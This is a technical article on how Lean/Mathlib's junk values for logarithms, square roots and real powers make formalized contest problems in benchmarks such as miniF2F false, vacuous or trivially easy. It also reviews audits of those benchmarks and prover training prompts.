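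If u = 0, both sides are 0 and the equation holds. If u is not 0, the equation becomes log₂ |u| − 1 = ½ log₂ |u|, because Mathlib's logarithms depend only on |u|, and so |u| = 4. Each possible value of u gives two or three values of x.

| u = log₄ x | Both sides of the equation | Values of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 1 and −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 256 and −256 |
| −4 | 1 | 1/256 and −1/256 |

At x = 1/256, for instance, log₁₆ x is −2 and log₄ x is −4. In Mathlib, log₂(−2) = log₂ 2 = 1 and log₄(−4) = log₄ 4 = 1, so the two sides agree. Of the seven solutions, only 256 is in the natural domain of the whole equation.

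The type ℕ in the miniF2F statement excludes four of the seven solutions (−1, −256 and the two fractions). The guard 0 < n excludes 0, which leaves 1 and 256. For a real variable, 0 < x would also leave 1/256, while 1 < x would leave only 256. A nested logarithm therefore also needs a guard on the outer logarithm's argument.

### A cube-root problem with no guard

Another miniF2F problem has the same spurious factor of −8 as x^(1/3) = 1. In the copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, it reads as follows, with a shortened name:

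```lean
theorem cube_root_5778 (r : ℝ)
    (h₀ : r ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 3) + 1 / r ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 3) = 3) :
    r ^ 3 + 1 / r ^ 3 = 5778 := by
  sorry
```

In ordinary mathematics, if u is the cube root of r, the equation u + 1/u = 3 gives u = (3 ± √5)/2, so r = u³ = 9 ± 4√5. The two values of r are reciprocals with sum 18, so r³ + 1/r³ = 18³ − 3 · 18 = 5778.

In Mathlib, r^(1/3) also takes the same two values of u at negative r. There it equals half the cube root of |r|, so r = −8u³, which gives r = −(72 + 32√5) ≈ −143.554 and r = −(72 − 32√5) ≈ −0.446. Both satisfy the hypothesis, but the goal fails at both because r³ + 1/r³ is negative when r is negative. The theorem as printed is therefore false, and adding the hypothesis 0 < r makes it true.

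Cao and colleagues list eight faulty problems in the miniF2F test set, including `amc12a_2020_p10` but not this one. However, copies of the benchmark differ, so the version they used may have had a guard. *MiniF2F*, an entry in Lean's package index, Reservoir, describes a copy whose maintainers have removed all the false statements they knew of. It is safest to apply the procedure to the exact text of the problem in use.

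### Missing guards that do no harm

Some unguarded statements are correct. Students of the 1983 AIME, another American contest, had to find the product of the real roots of

x² + 18x + 30 = 2√(x² + 18x + 45).

The miniF2F version does not require the expression under the root to be nonnegative. If it were negative, the right side would be 0 and the equation would give x² + 18x = −30. But then the expression under the root would be −30 + 45 = 15, which is positive. So there are no spurious solutions, and the product of the solutions is 20 as intended. Cao and colleagues likewise observe that in some miniF2F problems, a proof by contradiction can rule out values outside the usual domain.

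In another miniF2F problem, x and y have arithmetic mean 7 and geometric mean √19, and the goal is x² + y² = 158. The hypothesis √(xy) = √19 makes a separate assumption that xy ≥ 0 unnecessary. Its right side is positive, so xy must be positive and equal to 19. Since x + y = 14, x² + y² = 14² − 2 · 19 = 158.

Problem 12 of the 2019 AMC 12A is more instructive, because its formal version does have spurious solutions. In the original, x and y are positive numbers other than 1 with log₂ x = log_y 16 and xy = 64, and students have to find the square of log₂(x/y). The miniF2F version, in the copy on Hugging Face, omits the word "positive":

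```lean
theorem amc12a_2019_p12 (x y : ℝ) (h₀ : x ≠ 1 ∧ y ≠ 1)
    (h₁ : Real.log x / Real.log 2 = Real.log 16 / Real.log y)
    (h₂ : x * y = 64) :
    (Real.log (x / y) / Real.log 2) ^ 2 = 20 := by
  sorry
```

Random Math's solution sets k equal to both sides of the logarithmic equation, so x = 2^k and y = 2^(4/k). Then xy = 64 requires k + 4/k = 6, which gives k = 3 ± √5 and the answer 20. The two solution pairs are approximately (37.69, 1.698) and (1.698, 37.69).

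With two variables, the procedure splits into cases by the signs of both. Since xy = 64, neither variable is 0 and they have the same sign, so the only new case is x and y both negative. In that case, replacing x and y with −x and −y leaves both logarithms, the product xy and the quotient x/y unchanged, so the positive pair (−x, −y) satisfies the same equations.

The hypothesis h₀ excludes 1 but not −1, so the cases y = −1 and x = −1 need a separate check. Neither gives a solution. If y = −1, then x = −64, and the left side of h₁ is 6, while the right side is log 16 divided by 0, which is 0 in Lean. If x = −1, then y = −64, and the left side is 0, while the right side is 2/3.

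The formal hypotheses therefore have four solution pairs, the two intended ones and their negatives. The expression in the goal depends only on x/y, so it equals 20 at all four pairs, and the theorem is true. Spurious solutions make a theorem false only if the goal fails at one of them.

The proof works regardless of the signs of x and y. Let p = log x / log 2 and q = log y / log 2. Since xy = 64, Mathlib's product law, which requires only that x and y are nonzero, gives p + q = 6. The hypothesis h₁ is p = 4/q. If q were 0, p would also be 0, contradicting p + q = 6. So q is nonzero and pq = 4. The quotient law, which also requires only that x and y are nonzero, turns the left side of the goal into (p − q)², which equals (p + q)² − 4pq = 36 − 16 = 20.

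The argument depends on Mathlib's current convention for negative numbers. Before the 2020 change, the logarithm of a negative number was 0, and the statement would have been false. Under that older convention, x = y = −8 is a counterexample. Both sides of h₁ are 0 and the product xy is 64, but x/y is 1, so the left side of the goal is 0 instead of 20.

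## When a theorem becomes false, easier or empty

With √(x − 5) = √(2 − x) as a hypothesis and `False` as the goal, the theorem `no_root` is false, because every number from 2 to 5 satisfies the equation in Mathlib. The same equation can also stand in the goal:

```lean
theorem has_root :
    ∃ x : ℝ, Real.sqrt (x - 5) = Real.sqrt (2 - x) := by
  exact ⟨3, by norm_num⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". To prove a statement of this form, a user supplies a number, called a witness, and shows that it has the required property. Here 3 works, because both roots are then 0. The theorem is therefore true in Lean, although the equation has no solution with the usual real square root.

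The same junk values can make one theorem false and another provable, depending on where the expression appears. A spurious solution in a hypothesis is an extra case the theorem must cover, while in an existence goal it is an extra witness the prover can use. If a hypothesis is about every real number, junk values add requirements that can contradict each other.

### One unknown in a hypothesis

Problem 2 of the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all real x with

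√(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2.

The inequality √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2 holds when −1 ≤ x < 1 − √31/8 (about 0.304). Scholes (1998), in *IMO 1962*, warns solvers to keep the expressions under the roots from being negative, which restricts x to the interval from −1 to 3. On that interval the left side strictly decreases from 2 to −2, so the solutions run from −1 up to the point where it equals 1/2.

Without guards, the problem becomes:

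```lean
theorem imo_1962_p2_unguarded (x : ℝ)
    (h : √(3 - x) - √(x + 1) > 1 / 2) :
    -1 ≤ x ∧ x < 1 - √31 / 8 := by
  sorry
```

If x is less than −1, Lean's √(x + 1) is 0 and √(3 − x) is greater than 2, so the hypothesis √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/2 holds. At x = −2, for instance, the left side is √5 − 0 ≈ 2.236. If x is greater than 3, √(3 − x) is 0 and the difference is below −2, so the hypothesis fails. In Lean the solutions are therefore all the numbers below 1 − √31/8.

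The theorem is false only because its goal includes the lower bound. Every number below −1 satisfies x < 1 − √31/8, so a theorem with only the upper bound as its goal would be true without any guard. Its proof would have more cases than the paper version, since it would also have to cover x < −1 and x > 3.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues give two miniF2F versions of this problem. The first, which they label "DSP/Numina", has the same inequality and goal as the theorem above, and adds the guards `h₀ : 0 ≤ 3 - x` and `h₁ : 0 ≤ x + 1`.

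The guard `h₁` makes the theorem true, but it is also the first half of the goal in a slightly different form. In the full proof in Hugging Face's *imo_1962_p2*, one line derives −1 ≤ x from `h₁`, and the other 50 or so lines prove the upper bound. Squaring the inequality gives 4(x + 1)(3 − x) < 225/16, which rearranges to x² − 2x + 33/64 > 0. So either x < 1 − √31/8 or x > 1 + √31/8. The proof separately shows that x < 1, which rules out the second case.

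The guard makes the problem only slightly easier. On paper, −1 ≤ x also follows at once from the domain of √(x + 1), though a student has to notice this and the prover does not. The formal theorem proves only that every solution lies in the interval, while an answer to "find all x" should also show that every number in the interval is a solution.

### The version with a nested root

The second version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues print comes from Harmonic, a company that develops theorem provers. It formalizes a different inequality, with another root around the whole left side:

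√(√(3 − x) − √(x + 1)) > 1/2.

Art of Problem Solving's *1962 IMO Problems/Problem 2* solves this variant and notes that the official text of the problem has no outer root. Squaring both sides of the variant gives √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) > 1/4, where the official problem has 1/2, so the upper bound on x changes to 1 − √127/32, or about 0.648.

One formula gives both bounds. Suppose the difference of the two inner roots equals c, where c is between 0 and 2. Call the roots s and t, so that s − t = c and s² + t² = 4. Then (s + t)² = 8 − c², and since s² − t² = 2 − 2x,

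x = 1 − c√(8 − c²)/2.

With c = 1/2 this is 1 − √31/8, and with c = 1/4 it is 1 − √127/32.

Harmonic's version has the guards x ≤ 3, −1 ≤ x and 0 ≤ √(3 − x) − √(x + 1). Only −1 ≤ x is necessary, and it is the first half of the goal. If either of the other two fails, the inner difference is negative, so the outer root is 0, which is not greater than 1/2. But if x < −1, the inner difference is greater than 2, so the inequality holds.

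Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify the DSP/Numina version as a case of missing specification because it does not require the difference of the roots to be positive. They allow that this may not matter for solving the problem, and it doesn't, because the inequality already makes the difference greater than 1/2. The more important discrepancy is the outer root, because a prover evaluated on one version has not proved the other. The informal statement they print also has "<" where the problem has ">". Taken literally, it would be false on paper too, because x = 1 makes the left side 0 but lies above the claimed bound.

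### Extra cases and missing cases

The miniF2F cube-root problem with the answer 5778 is false for the same reason as the unguarded IMO problem. Negative values of r satisfy its hypothesis but not its goal. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) reports a Lean proof that the statement is false, using a negative counterexample. Kimina Prover, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, failed on the original statement but succeeded on the paper's corrected version.

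A lost solution has the opposite effect, because it removes a case. The equation x^(1/3) = −2 loses its only solution, −8, so the following theorem is true:

```lean
theorem cube_root_neg (x : ℝ)
    (h : x ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 3) = -2) :
    x = -8 := by
  sorry
```

A *vacuous statement* is a theorem whose hypotheses contradict each other, so that any conclusion follows. `cube_root_neg` is an example. It looks right because its goal contains the correct answer, but one can prove it without deriving that answer, and it would also be true with the goal `x = 5`.

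### Goals about every number and about some number

A goal stated for every real number also covers numbers outside the natural domain. Mathlib's `log_le_sub_one_of_pos` is the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 for positive x. Without that hypothesis the inequality is false, since at x = 0, where Mathlib defines log x as 0, it becomes 0 ≤ −1. The weaker inequality log x ≤ x does hold at 0, and Mathlib's `log_le_self` requires only 0 ≤ x. Occasionally an inequality holds for every real x despite the junk values, as x ≤ exp(log x) does.

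Existence goals get easier instead. The theorem `has_root` is an extreme case, since the claim is false on paper. A junk witness can also shorten the proof of a claim that is true. For example, the equation log x = −x has a solution near 0.567. The usual proof that a solution exists compares the two sides at two points. At 1/2 the logarithm is about −0.693, which is below −1/2, and at 1 it is 0, which is above −1. By the intermediate value theorem, the two sides are equal somewhere in between. In Lean there is a shorter proof:

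```lean
theorem log_eq_neg : ∃ x : ℝ, Real.log x = -x := by
  exact ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

At x = 0 both sides are 0, so the proof needs neither continuity nor the intermediate value theorem. The problem would count as solved on a benchmark. The theorem doesn't look suspicious, because the claim is true in ordinary mathematics and the kernel accepts the proof. Only someone who reads the proof will see that the witness is 0.

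Junk values can make a true claim that an equation has exactly one solution (`∃!` in Lean) false, or a false one true. For example, log x + log(x + 3) = log 4 has one solution on paper but two in Lean, so the claim becomes false. It becomes true for √x = x + 4, which has no solution on paper and only −4 in Lean.

Counting can go wrong in a stranger way. Suppose a problem asks how many real solutions √(x − 5) = √(2 − x) has. On paper the answer is 0. Mathlib's function `Set.ncard` returns the number of elements of a set, so a formalizer might write:

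```lean
theorem count_roots :
    {x : ℝ | Real.sqrt (x - 5) =
      Real.sqrt (2 - x)}.ncard = 0 := by
  sorry
```

This is true only because two errors cancel. The set is the interval from 2 to 5, which is infinite, and `Set.ncard` returns 0 as a junk value for every infinite set.

### Assumptions about every real number

Functional equations are a common type of contest problem. They give an equation that an unknown function f satisfies and ask for f or for one of its values. One example is

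f(√x + 1) = x + 2√x.

On paper x is nonnegative. The right side equals (√x + 1)² − 1, so f(t) = t² − 1 for every t ≥ 1, and f(3) = 8. A direct formalization is:

```lean
theorem f_three (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x : ℝ,
      f (Real.sqrt x + 1) = x + 2 * Real.sqrt x) :
    f 3 = 8 := by
  sorry
```

The hypothesis `h` applies to every real x, including negative numbers, whose square root is 0 in Mathlib. It therefore gives f(1) = −1 at x = −1 and f(1) = −2 at x = −2. No function has two values at 1, so no f satisfies `h` and the theorem is vacuous. A prover can use this contradiction to derive f(3) = 8 without the substitution t = √x + 1, or to derive any other value, such as f(3) = 100.

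The logarithm causes the same problem. If f(log x) = x for every positive x, then f is the exponential function. In Lean, assuming the equation for every real x is contradictory, because log 1 and log(−1) are both 0. The full proof is short:

```lean
theorem f_log_false (f : ℝ → ℝ)
    (h : ∀ x : ℝ, f (Real.log x) = x) : False := by
  have h1 := h 1
  have h2 := h (-1)
  rw [Real.log_one] at h1
  rw [Real.log_neg_eq_log, Real.log_one] at h2
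  linarith
```

The two `have` lines apply the assumption to 1 and −1. After the rewriting steps, `h1` is f(0) = 1 and `h2` is f(0) = −1. `linarith`, a tactic for linear equations and inequalities, finds the contradiction. To prove any other goal from the same assumption, a user first applies `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with `False`, and then continues as above.

This proof of `False` depends on the assumption `h`, so it shows only that no function f satisfies `h`. It does not make Lean itself inconsistent.

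**Contradictory equations.** Some f satisfies the assumption "f(g(x)) = k(x) for every real x" exactly when k(a) = k(b) for all a and b with g(a) = g(b). The square root and the logarithm are injective on their natural domains, so the paper versions above can be satisfied. Mathlib's versions are not injective on the reals, so the right side must also agree at inputs where they take the same value. For example, f(√x + 1) = 2√x can still be satisfied in Mathlib, because at every negative x it becomes f(1) = 0, the same condition as at x = 0.

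An equation f(log x) = g(x) can hold for all real x only if g takes the same value at x and −x, and also at 0 and 1. The function g(x) = x² meets the first condition but not the second, since x = 0 gives f(0) = 0 and x = 1 gives f(0) = 1. If the formalizer assumes f(log x) = x only for x ≥ 0, the inputs 0 and 1 still give f(0) two values, so the guard has to be 0 < x.

Assumptions can also contradict each other when a theorem contains no logarithm or root, if a function is given too large a domain. Suppose f is a function on the positive reals with f(xy) = f(x) + f(y) and f(2) = 1, and the problem asks for f(8), which is 3. If a formalizer gives f the type `ℝ → ℝ` and assumes the equation for all real x and y, then setting x = 2 and y = 0 gives f(0) = f(2) + f(0), so f(2) = 0, which contradicts f(2) = 1. The intended function, the base-2 logarithm, doesn't satisfy the equation for all real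 x and y either, because Mathlib's product law for logarithms excludes 0.

**Harmless cases.** The convention 1/0 = 0 is less dangerous here, because x and 1/x still determine each other for every real x. A well-known exercise asks for the function f that satisfies f(x) + 2f(1/x) = 3x for all nonzero x, and the solution is f(x) = 2/x − x. If a formalizer forgets to exclude 0, the equation at 0 becomes 3f(0) = 0, so f(0) = 0, which is also Lean's value for 2/0 − 0.

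Assumptions about every natural number n can also be harmless. In another miniF2F problem, an infinitely nested root √(x + √(x + …)) equals 9, and the answer is x = 72. The corrected version by Ospanov and colleagues describes the nested root as the limit of a sequence with u(n + 1) = √(x + u(n)). These equations cannot contradict each other, because each one sets a different term. Mathlib's square root is continuous everywhere, so the limit satisfies 9 = √(x + 9), which gives x = 72. The theorem would be true even without the guard 0 ≤ x that their version includes.

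Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a vacuous statement in an early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems. The original problem, from the 2011 IMO shortlist, concerns an infinite word made of two letters that repeats with shortest period N. To express "shortest", the formalizer assumed that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is a natural number below N, and Mathlib counts it as a period of every function, since shifting by 0 changes nothing. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model-generated proof that derives `False` from this assumption and obtains the goal with `exfalso`. They stress that the defect is in the formalization, not in Lean. The benchmark has since excluded 0.

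Ammanamanchi and colleagues write in their definitions of error types that leaving out content typically makes a problem easier. This is correct if the formalizer drops part of the goal, or omits a guard inside an assumption such as `h` in `f_three`. Omitting a guard on the theorem's own unknown has the opposite effect. For example, the unguarded IMO problem covers more numbers than the guarded one and is false.

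### Maxima and minima

On paper, √(x − 2) + √(6 − x) is defined only for x between 2 and 6, and its maximum is 2√2 ≈ 2.828. Its square is 4 + 2√((x − 2)(6 − x)), which is greatest at x = 4, where it equals 8.

In Lean, √(x − 2) + √(6 − x) has no maximum. For x < 2 the first root is 0 and the second grows without limit as x decreases. At x = −10, for example, the sum is 0 + √16 = 4. For x > 6 the second root is 0 and the first grows without limit as x increases. The claimed bound of 2√2 holds exactly when −2 ≤ x ≤ 10.

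The effect on the theorem depends on how the formalizer expresses "maximum". Mathlib's `IsGreatest S M` means that M belongs to the set S and that no element of S is larger. It can stand in the goal:

```lean
theorem max_in_goal :
    IsGreatest (Set.range fun x : ℝ =>
      Real.sqrt (x - 2) + Real.sqrt (6 - x))
      (2 * Real.sqrt 2) := by
  sorry
```

Here `Set.range` is the set of all values of the function. This theorem is false, because 4 is one of the values. But a formalizer can also give the maximum a name and assume that it is the maximum:

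```lean
theorem max_in_hypothesis (M : ℝ)
    (h : IsGreatest (Set.range fun x : ℝ =>
      Real.sqrt (x - 2) + Real.sqrt (6 - x)) M) :
    M = 2 * Real.sqrt 2 := by
  sorry
```

Since no maximum exists, no M satisfies `h`, and the theorem is vacuous. A third option is Mathlib's `sSup`, which returns the least upper bound of a set. This set has no real upper bound, so `sSup` returns its junk value, 0. This makes it false that the least upper bound is 2√2 and true that it is 0.

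On paper, the minimum of the same expression is 2, at x = 2 and x = 6. Lean gives the same minimum at the same two points, because outside [2, 6] one root is 0 and the other is greater than 2.

A single junk value can also change a minimum without removing it. On paper, x − log x has minimum 1, at x = 1. If the formalizer requires only x ≥ 0, the minimum becomes 0, because Lean evaluates 0 − log 0 as 0. With no condition on x, there is no minimum, because the expression tends to −∞ as x does.

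### Effects by position

The table lists the effects by the position of the expression.

| Position | What junk values do | Effect on the theorem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis about one unknown | add solutions | harder or false | IMO 1962 Problem 2 at x = −2 |
| Hypothesis about one unknown | remove solutions | easier or vacuous | x^(1/3) = −2 |
| Goal about every real x | add inputs to check | harder or false | log x ≤ x − 1 at x = 0 |
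| Existence goal | add witnesses | easier, or true when false on paper | √(x − 5) = √(2 − x) at x = 3 |
| Assumption about every real x | add requirements | easier or vacuous | f(log x) = x at 1 and −1 |
| Maximum in the goal | add larger values | false | √(x − 2) + √(6 − x) at x = −10 |
| Maximum in a hypothesis | add larger values | vacuous | the same expression |

Once someone has chosen the right numbers, Lean's automation can often finish the proof. The tactic `simp` simplifies expressions using lemmas that Mathlib's contributors have marked for this purpose. The marked lemmas include `log_zero`, `log_one` and `log_neg_eq_log`, so `simp` evaluates log 0, log 1 and log(−1). It could replace both rewriting lines in `f_log_false`. The lemma `log_eq_zero` is marked too, so `simp` splits a hypothesis log x = 0 into its three cases.

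For the square root, Mathlib marks `sqrt_zero` and `sqrt_one` as `simp` lemmas, but not `sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos` (√x = 0 when x ≤ 0), `sqrt_eq_zero'` or `sqrt_eq_cases`. The lemma `sqrt_eq_zero` is marked, but it applies only if `simp` can prove 0 ≤ x, so `simp` alone does not reduce √(−1) to 0. The tactic `norm_num` does, because Mathlib's *norm_num extension for Real.sqrt* has separate cases for negative integers and negative fractions. The proof of `has_root` relies on this, and `norm_num` can also evaluate the two roots needed to refute the assumption in `f_three`. If the argument contains a variable, as with √(x + 1) for x < −1, the user has to supply `sqrt_eq_zero_of_nonpos` by name.

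None of these lemmas helps to find the numbers, so a person or a language model has to think of applying the assumption to 1 and −1. This limits automatic checks for vacuous statements. The check by Ammanamanchi and colleagues tries to refute the hypotheses with `simp` and `omega`, a tactic for integer arithmetic. Neither tactic substitutes specific values for x, so the check would probably miss the contradiction in f(log x) = x.

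## What benchmark audits and prover instructions show

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote twelve automatic checks for Lean benchmarks, including the check for contradictory hypotheses. Another flags logarithms, square roots and inverses whose arguments may lie outside the natural domain. It produced 540 warnings, and the researchers reviewed only a small sample by hand.

### What the 540 findings count

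The audit covers five benchmarks: miniF2F, CombiBench, ProofNet (371 problems from undergraduate textbooks), FormalMATH (5,560 problems from olympiad to undergraduate level) and ProverBench (325 problems, mostly from textbooks and tutorials). Some exist in several versions, so the audit includes 13 variants with 10,318 entries in total.

| Benchmark | Variants | Entries | Domain findings |
|---|---|---|---|
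| FormalMATH, full set | 1 | 5,560 | 351 |
| FormalMATH Lite | 1 | 425 | 33 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 121 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 16 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 19 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 0 |

The checker goes through every expression in a statement. For a square root of x it sets up the goal 0 ≤ x, for a logarithm 0 < x, and for an inverse x ≠ 0. It then tries to prove the goal from the statement's hypotheses with the tactics `assumption`, `simp` and `omega`, and reports a finding if all three fail. Inverses belong to the same category, so some of the 540 findings concern neither a logarithm nor a root. The appendix does not list real powers among the functions the checker looks for.

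The total also counts some material more than once. FormalMATH Lite is a subset of the full FormalMATH set, and two of the miniF2F variants contain the same formalizations, split differently into training and test problems. Counting only the variant with the most findings for each benchmark leaves 409 findings. These may come from fewer than 409 problems, because the checker reports individual expressions and one problem can contain several.

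A finding does not prove that a guard is missing, because the three tactics prove only about 60% of valid guards, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues. For example, if a statement contains log x for a real x and assumes 1 < x, the guard 0 < x follows. But `assumption` fails because it needs 0 < x itself as a hypothesis, and `omega` fails because it works only with integers and natural numbers.

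A missing guard also does not prove that a theorem is wrong. The checker would probably flag the square root in the 1983 AIME problem, where the equation rules out negative arguments. It could also flag the miniF2F version of 2019 AMC 12A Problem 12, which allows negative x and y but is still true.

Language models sorted the findings, using the surrounding code as context. First, 55 findings from ProverBench were labelled by hand, and 42 were judged to be real issues. Only ten of the 55 concerned the domain of an analytic function, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classified eight of those ten correctly. Filtering with GPT-5.2 then reduced the domain findings across all of ProverBench from 151 to 83. The starting figure of 151 conflicts with the 19 in the main count for the same benchmark, and the paper does not explain the difference.

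Of the 4,833 findings of all kinds, 398 come with a mechanical proof that something is wrong, such as a counterexample. The counterexample search tries small values, including the integers from −10 to 10, and relies on Lean to check each one by computation. Lean cannot decide an equation between real logarithms this way, so the search would miss −4 as a counterexample to `log_sum` even though −4 is in its range. The appendix contains one example about the domain of a square root, IMO 1962 Problem 2, but the condition the authors found missing there makes no difference. It contains no confirmed example with a logarithm. It is therefore unknown how many of FormalMATH's 351 findings are real defects.

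### Guards in the miniF2F revision

Ospanov and colleagues checked all 488 miniF2F problems by hand and found 16 that were unprovable. The causes included missing brackets and the wrong choice of Mathlib function. The clearest domain error in their examples is in the cube-root problem whose answer is 5778, for which they offer three repairs.

The simplest fix adds the hypothesis 0 ≤ r. The revised benchmark instead uses a new power function, `qpow`, that returns −((−x)^q) for negative x. The revised statement uses `qpow` only with q = 1/3, where it gives the value taught in school. It would be a poor general replacement because it makes the square of −2 equal to −4.

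The remaining repair adds the condition

r^(1/3) ≠ ½ · (−r)^(1/3).

This condition excludes both negative roots of the equation, though Ospanov and colleagues describe it as excluding the only possible one. It fails for every r ≤ 0, because its two sides are equal there. For positive r, the right side is a quarter of the left, so the condition holds, which makes it an obscure way of writing 0 < r.

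The revision also removes guards. In miniF2F, Problem 4 of the 1990 AIME had three hypotheses stating that the denominators in this equation are not zero:

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) − 2/(x² − 10x − 69) = 0.

The paper deletes these hypotheses because contestants did not receive them, and correctly observes that the theorem does not need them. The denominators are zero when x² − 10x is 29, 45 or 69, and in Lean the left side then equals −1/80, 7/48 and 1/15. None of these is 0, so there is no spurious solution. A prover now has to work this out, which makes the problem harder, as intended.

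Changes of this kind may partly explain why the audit has more warnings for the revised benchmark than for older copies. One revised variant has 31 domain warnings and 45 division-by-zero warnings, compared with 16 and 25 in Harmonic's version. These counts alone would make the revised benchmark look worse, even though it was checked more carefully.

A different example suggests that missing guards can start with the wording of the informal problem. Problem 2 of the 1960 IMO asks when

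4x²/(1 − √(2x + 1))² < 2x + 9.

The answer is −1/2 ≤ x < 45/8 with x ≠ 0. Lean adds spurious solutions both below −1/2 and at x = 0. At x = −1 the square root is 0 and the inequality becomes 4 < 7. At x = 0 it becomes 0/0 < 9, which is true because Lean evaluates 0/0 as 0.

When Ospanov and colleagues gave the original wording to Herald, a language model that translates problems into Lean, it produced a statement with no guards and the wrong upper bound, 11/2. They then rewrote the problem to say that the root must be defined and the denominator nonzero. Herald translated this version correctly, with both guards. OpenAI's o4-mini had included both guards even with the original wording. This is only one problem, and the new wording also included the answer, so the improvement may not be due to the domain conditions alone.

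### Conditions the source leaves out

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, many of them open research problems, that Google DeepMind researchers and outside contributors maintain. Its taxonomy classifies unfaithful statements by where the error arose:

- **Translation:** the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean statement differs from it.
- **Underspecified:** the informal text is accurate but leaves out a detail.
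- **Source:** the informal text is not what its author intended.

A missing guard can belong to either of the first two levels. If a contest problem contains log x and leaves the reader to infer that x is positive, the text is underspecified, and the taxonomy classifies this as "implicit conventions". But 2019 AMC 12A Problem 12 states that x and y are positive, and the miniF2F version omits the word, which is a translation error.

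Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. Two types of translation error account for 83% of them, and implicit conventions and the three other types together account for the remaining 50 or so. These figures do not show how common missing guards are, because the categories do not depend on which function is involved. Over half of the collection also consists of research conjectures in number theory and combinatorics, which differ from contest problems about logarithms.

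### The effect on scores

None of these works separates the effect of missing guards on prover scores from that of other defects. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with mechanically proven faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected statements and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. They also found that provers scored lower on ProofNet after other researchers repaired statements that were too weak, but do not report how many of those repairs concerned a function's domain.

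Ospanov and colleagues ran five provers on their repaired versions of the 13 unprovable problems in miniF2F's test half, and each prover solved between four and eight. These totals again combine problems that had missing brackets with problems that had domain errors. The only result specific to a single domain error is that Kimina Prover solved the repaired cube-root problem.

Even so, 16 of the 488 problems are unprovable, so no prover can validly solve more than 472, or 96.7%. *Formal Conjectures* cites accuracies above 99% on miniF2F, which are possible only on a corrected copy. A single false problem lowers the highest possible score on one half of the benchmark by about 0.4 percentage points, which can matter when the best provers are less than a point apart.

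### A wrong rule for the logarithm

In Mathlib, `Real.log x` is log |x| for negative x, but the audit's appendix gives it as 0 for every x ≤ 0 in three places: a list of Lean hazards, the description of the domain checker, and the prompt for the language model that filters the checker's findings. The appendix's rule was true of Mathlib until the 2020 change and is still true of Rocq's `ln`.

A reviewer who used this rule to check `log_sum`, the theorem that log x + log(x + 3) = log 4 implies x = 1, would wrongly conclude that it is true. Under the rule, both logarithms are 0 at x = −4, so −4 is not a solution. Between −3 and 0 the equation becomes log(x + 3) = log 4, whose solution, 1, is outside that interval. In Mathlib, −4 is a solution, so the theorem is false.

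The audit's static checker is not affected, because it requires 0 < x regardless of the junk value. It should flag both logarithms in `log_sum`. The wrong rule could cause a mistake in the filtering step, where a language model is prompted to decide whether the guard follows from the hypotheses. Under that rule, 1 would be the only solution, so the guard would follow, and a model that obeyed the prompt would dismiss a correct warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that filtering kept every known real issue in ProverBench, so there is no evidence that this has happened.

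The wrong rule can also make a true theorem look false:

| Statement | Under the wrong rule | In Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| log x + log(x + 3) = log 4 implies x = 1 | true | false at x = −4 |
| 0 < log x implies 1 < x | true | false at x = −5 |
| log(xy) = log x + log y for nonzero x and y | false at x = y = −2 | true |
| 2019 AMC 12A Problem 12, miniF2F version | false at x = y = −8 | true |

The audit's list of hazards contains a similar mistake about the inverse sine, again based on the assumption that a junk value must be 0. It gives `Real.arcsin x` as 0 when |x| > 1, but Mathlib's value is π/2 for x > 1 and −π/2 for x < −1.

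### The guide in Seed-Prover 1.5's prompts

The same rule for the logarithm appears in the instructions for a prover from ByteDance, which Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues describe in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025). To prove a difficult theorem, the system first writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A second model, the sketch model, turns this into a Lean outline of several unproved lemmas and a main proof that combines them. A third model then tries to prove each lemma in Lean.

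An outline is useless if one of its lemmas is false, so when the developers train the sketch model, they ask a language model to look for a proof or counterexample for each lemma. They found that this took fewer resources than trying to disprove the lemma in Lean. The prompt includes a guide called "Lean 4 Corner Cases and Junk Values" and tells the language model to apply its rules rigorously. If a lemma holds in ordinary mathematics but fails because of a junk value, the language model must mark it as incorrect.

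If any lemma is incorrect, the whole outline is rejected. Otherwise, another language model grades the outline's quality, including how it handles junk values. The sketch model receives a reward of +1 if the outline has at least three lemmas, passes Lean's check and gets a quality score of at least 0.7. In all other cases it receives −1.

The guide gives the correct values for division by zero and for the square root of a negative number, but wrongly gives `Real.log x` as 0 for all x ≤ 0. A model that follows it would accept `log_sum` as a lemma and reject the product law for nonzero numbers, which is in Mathlib. The sketch model would then be rewarded for a false lemma or penalized for a true one. The guide doesn't cover real powers, such as (−8)^(1/3), which is 1 in Mathlib.

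One of the guide's examples is wrong for a related reason. The guide tells the model to treat "the derivative of log is 1/x" as unprovable if the formal statement lacks a condition such as x ≠ 0. In Mathlib, however, the equation `deriv Real.log x = 1 / x` holds for every real x. For negative x, `Real.log x` equals log |x|, whose derivative is 1/x. At x = 0 both sides are 0, because `deriv` returns 0 where a function has no derivative and Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. The stronger claim that the logarithm has a derivative at x does need x ≠ 0.

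These mistakes probably matter less when the trained system is solving problems. The third model then tries both to prove and to disprove each lemma in Lean, and the sketch model has to revise its outline if a lemma turns out to be false. Lean uses Mathlib's definition of the logarithm, so a wrong rule in a prompt cannot make the kernel accept a false lemma. *Seed-Prover 1.5* does not report how often the guide changed a verdict during training, and a language model that has learned the correct definition might not follow the guide.

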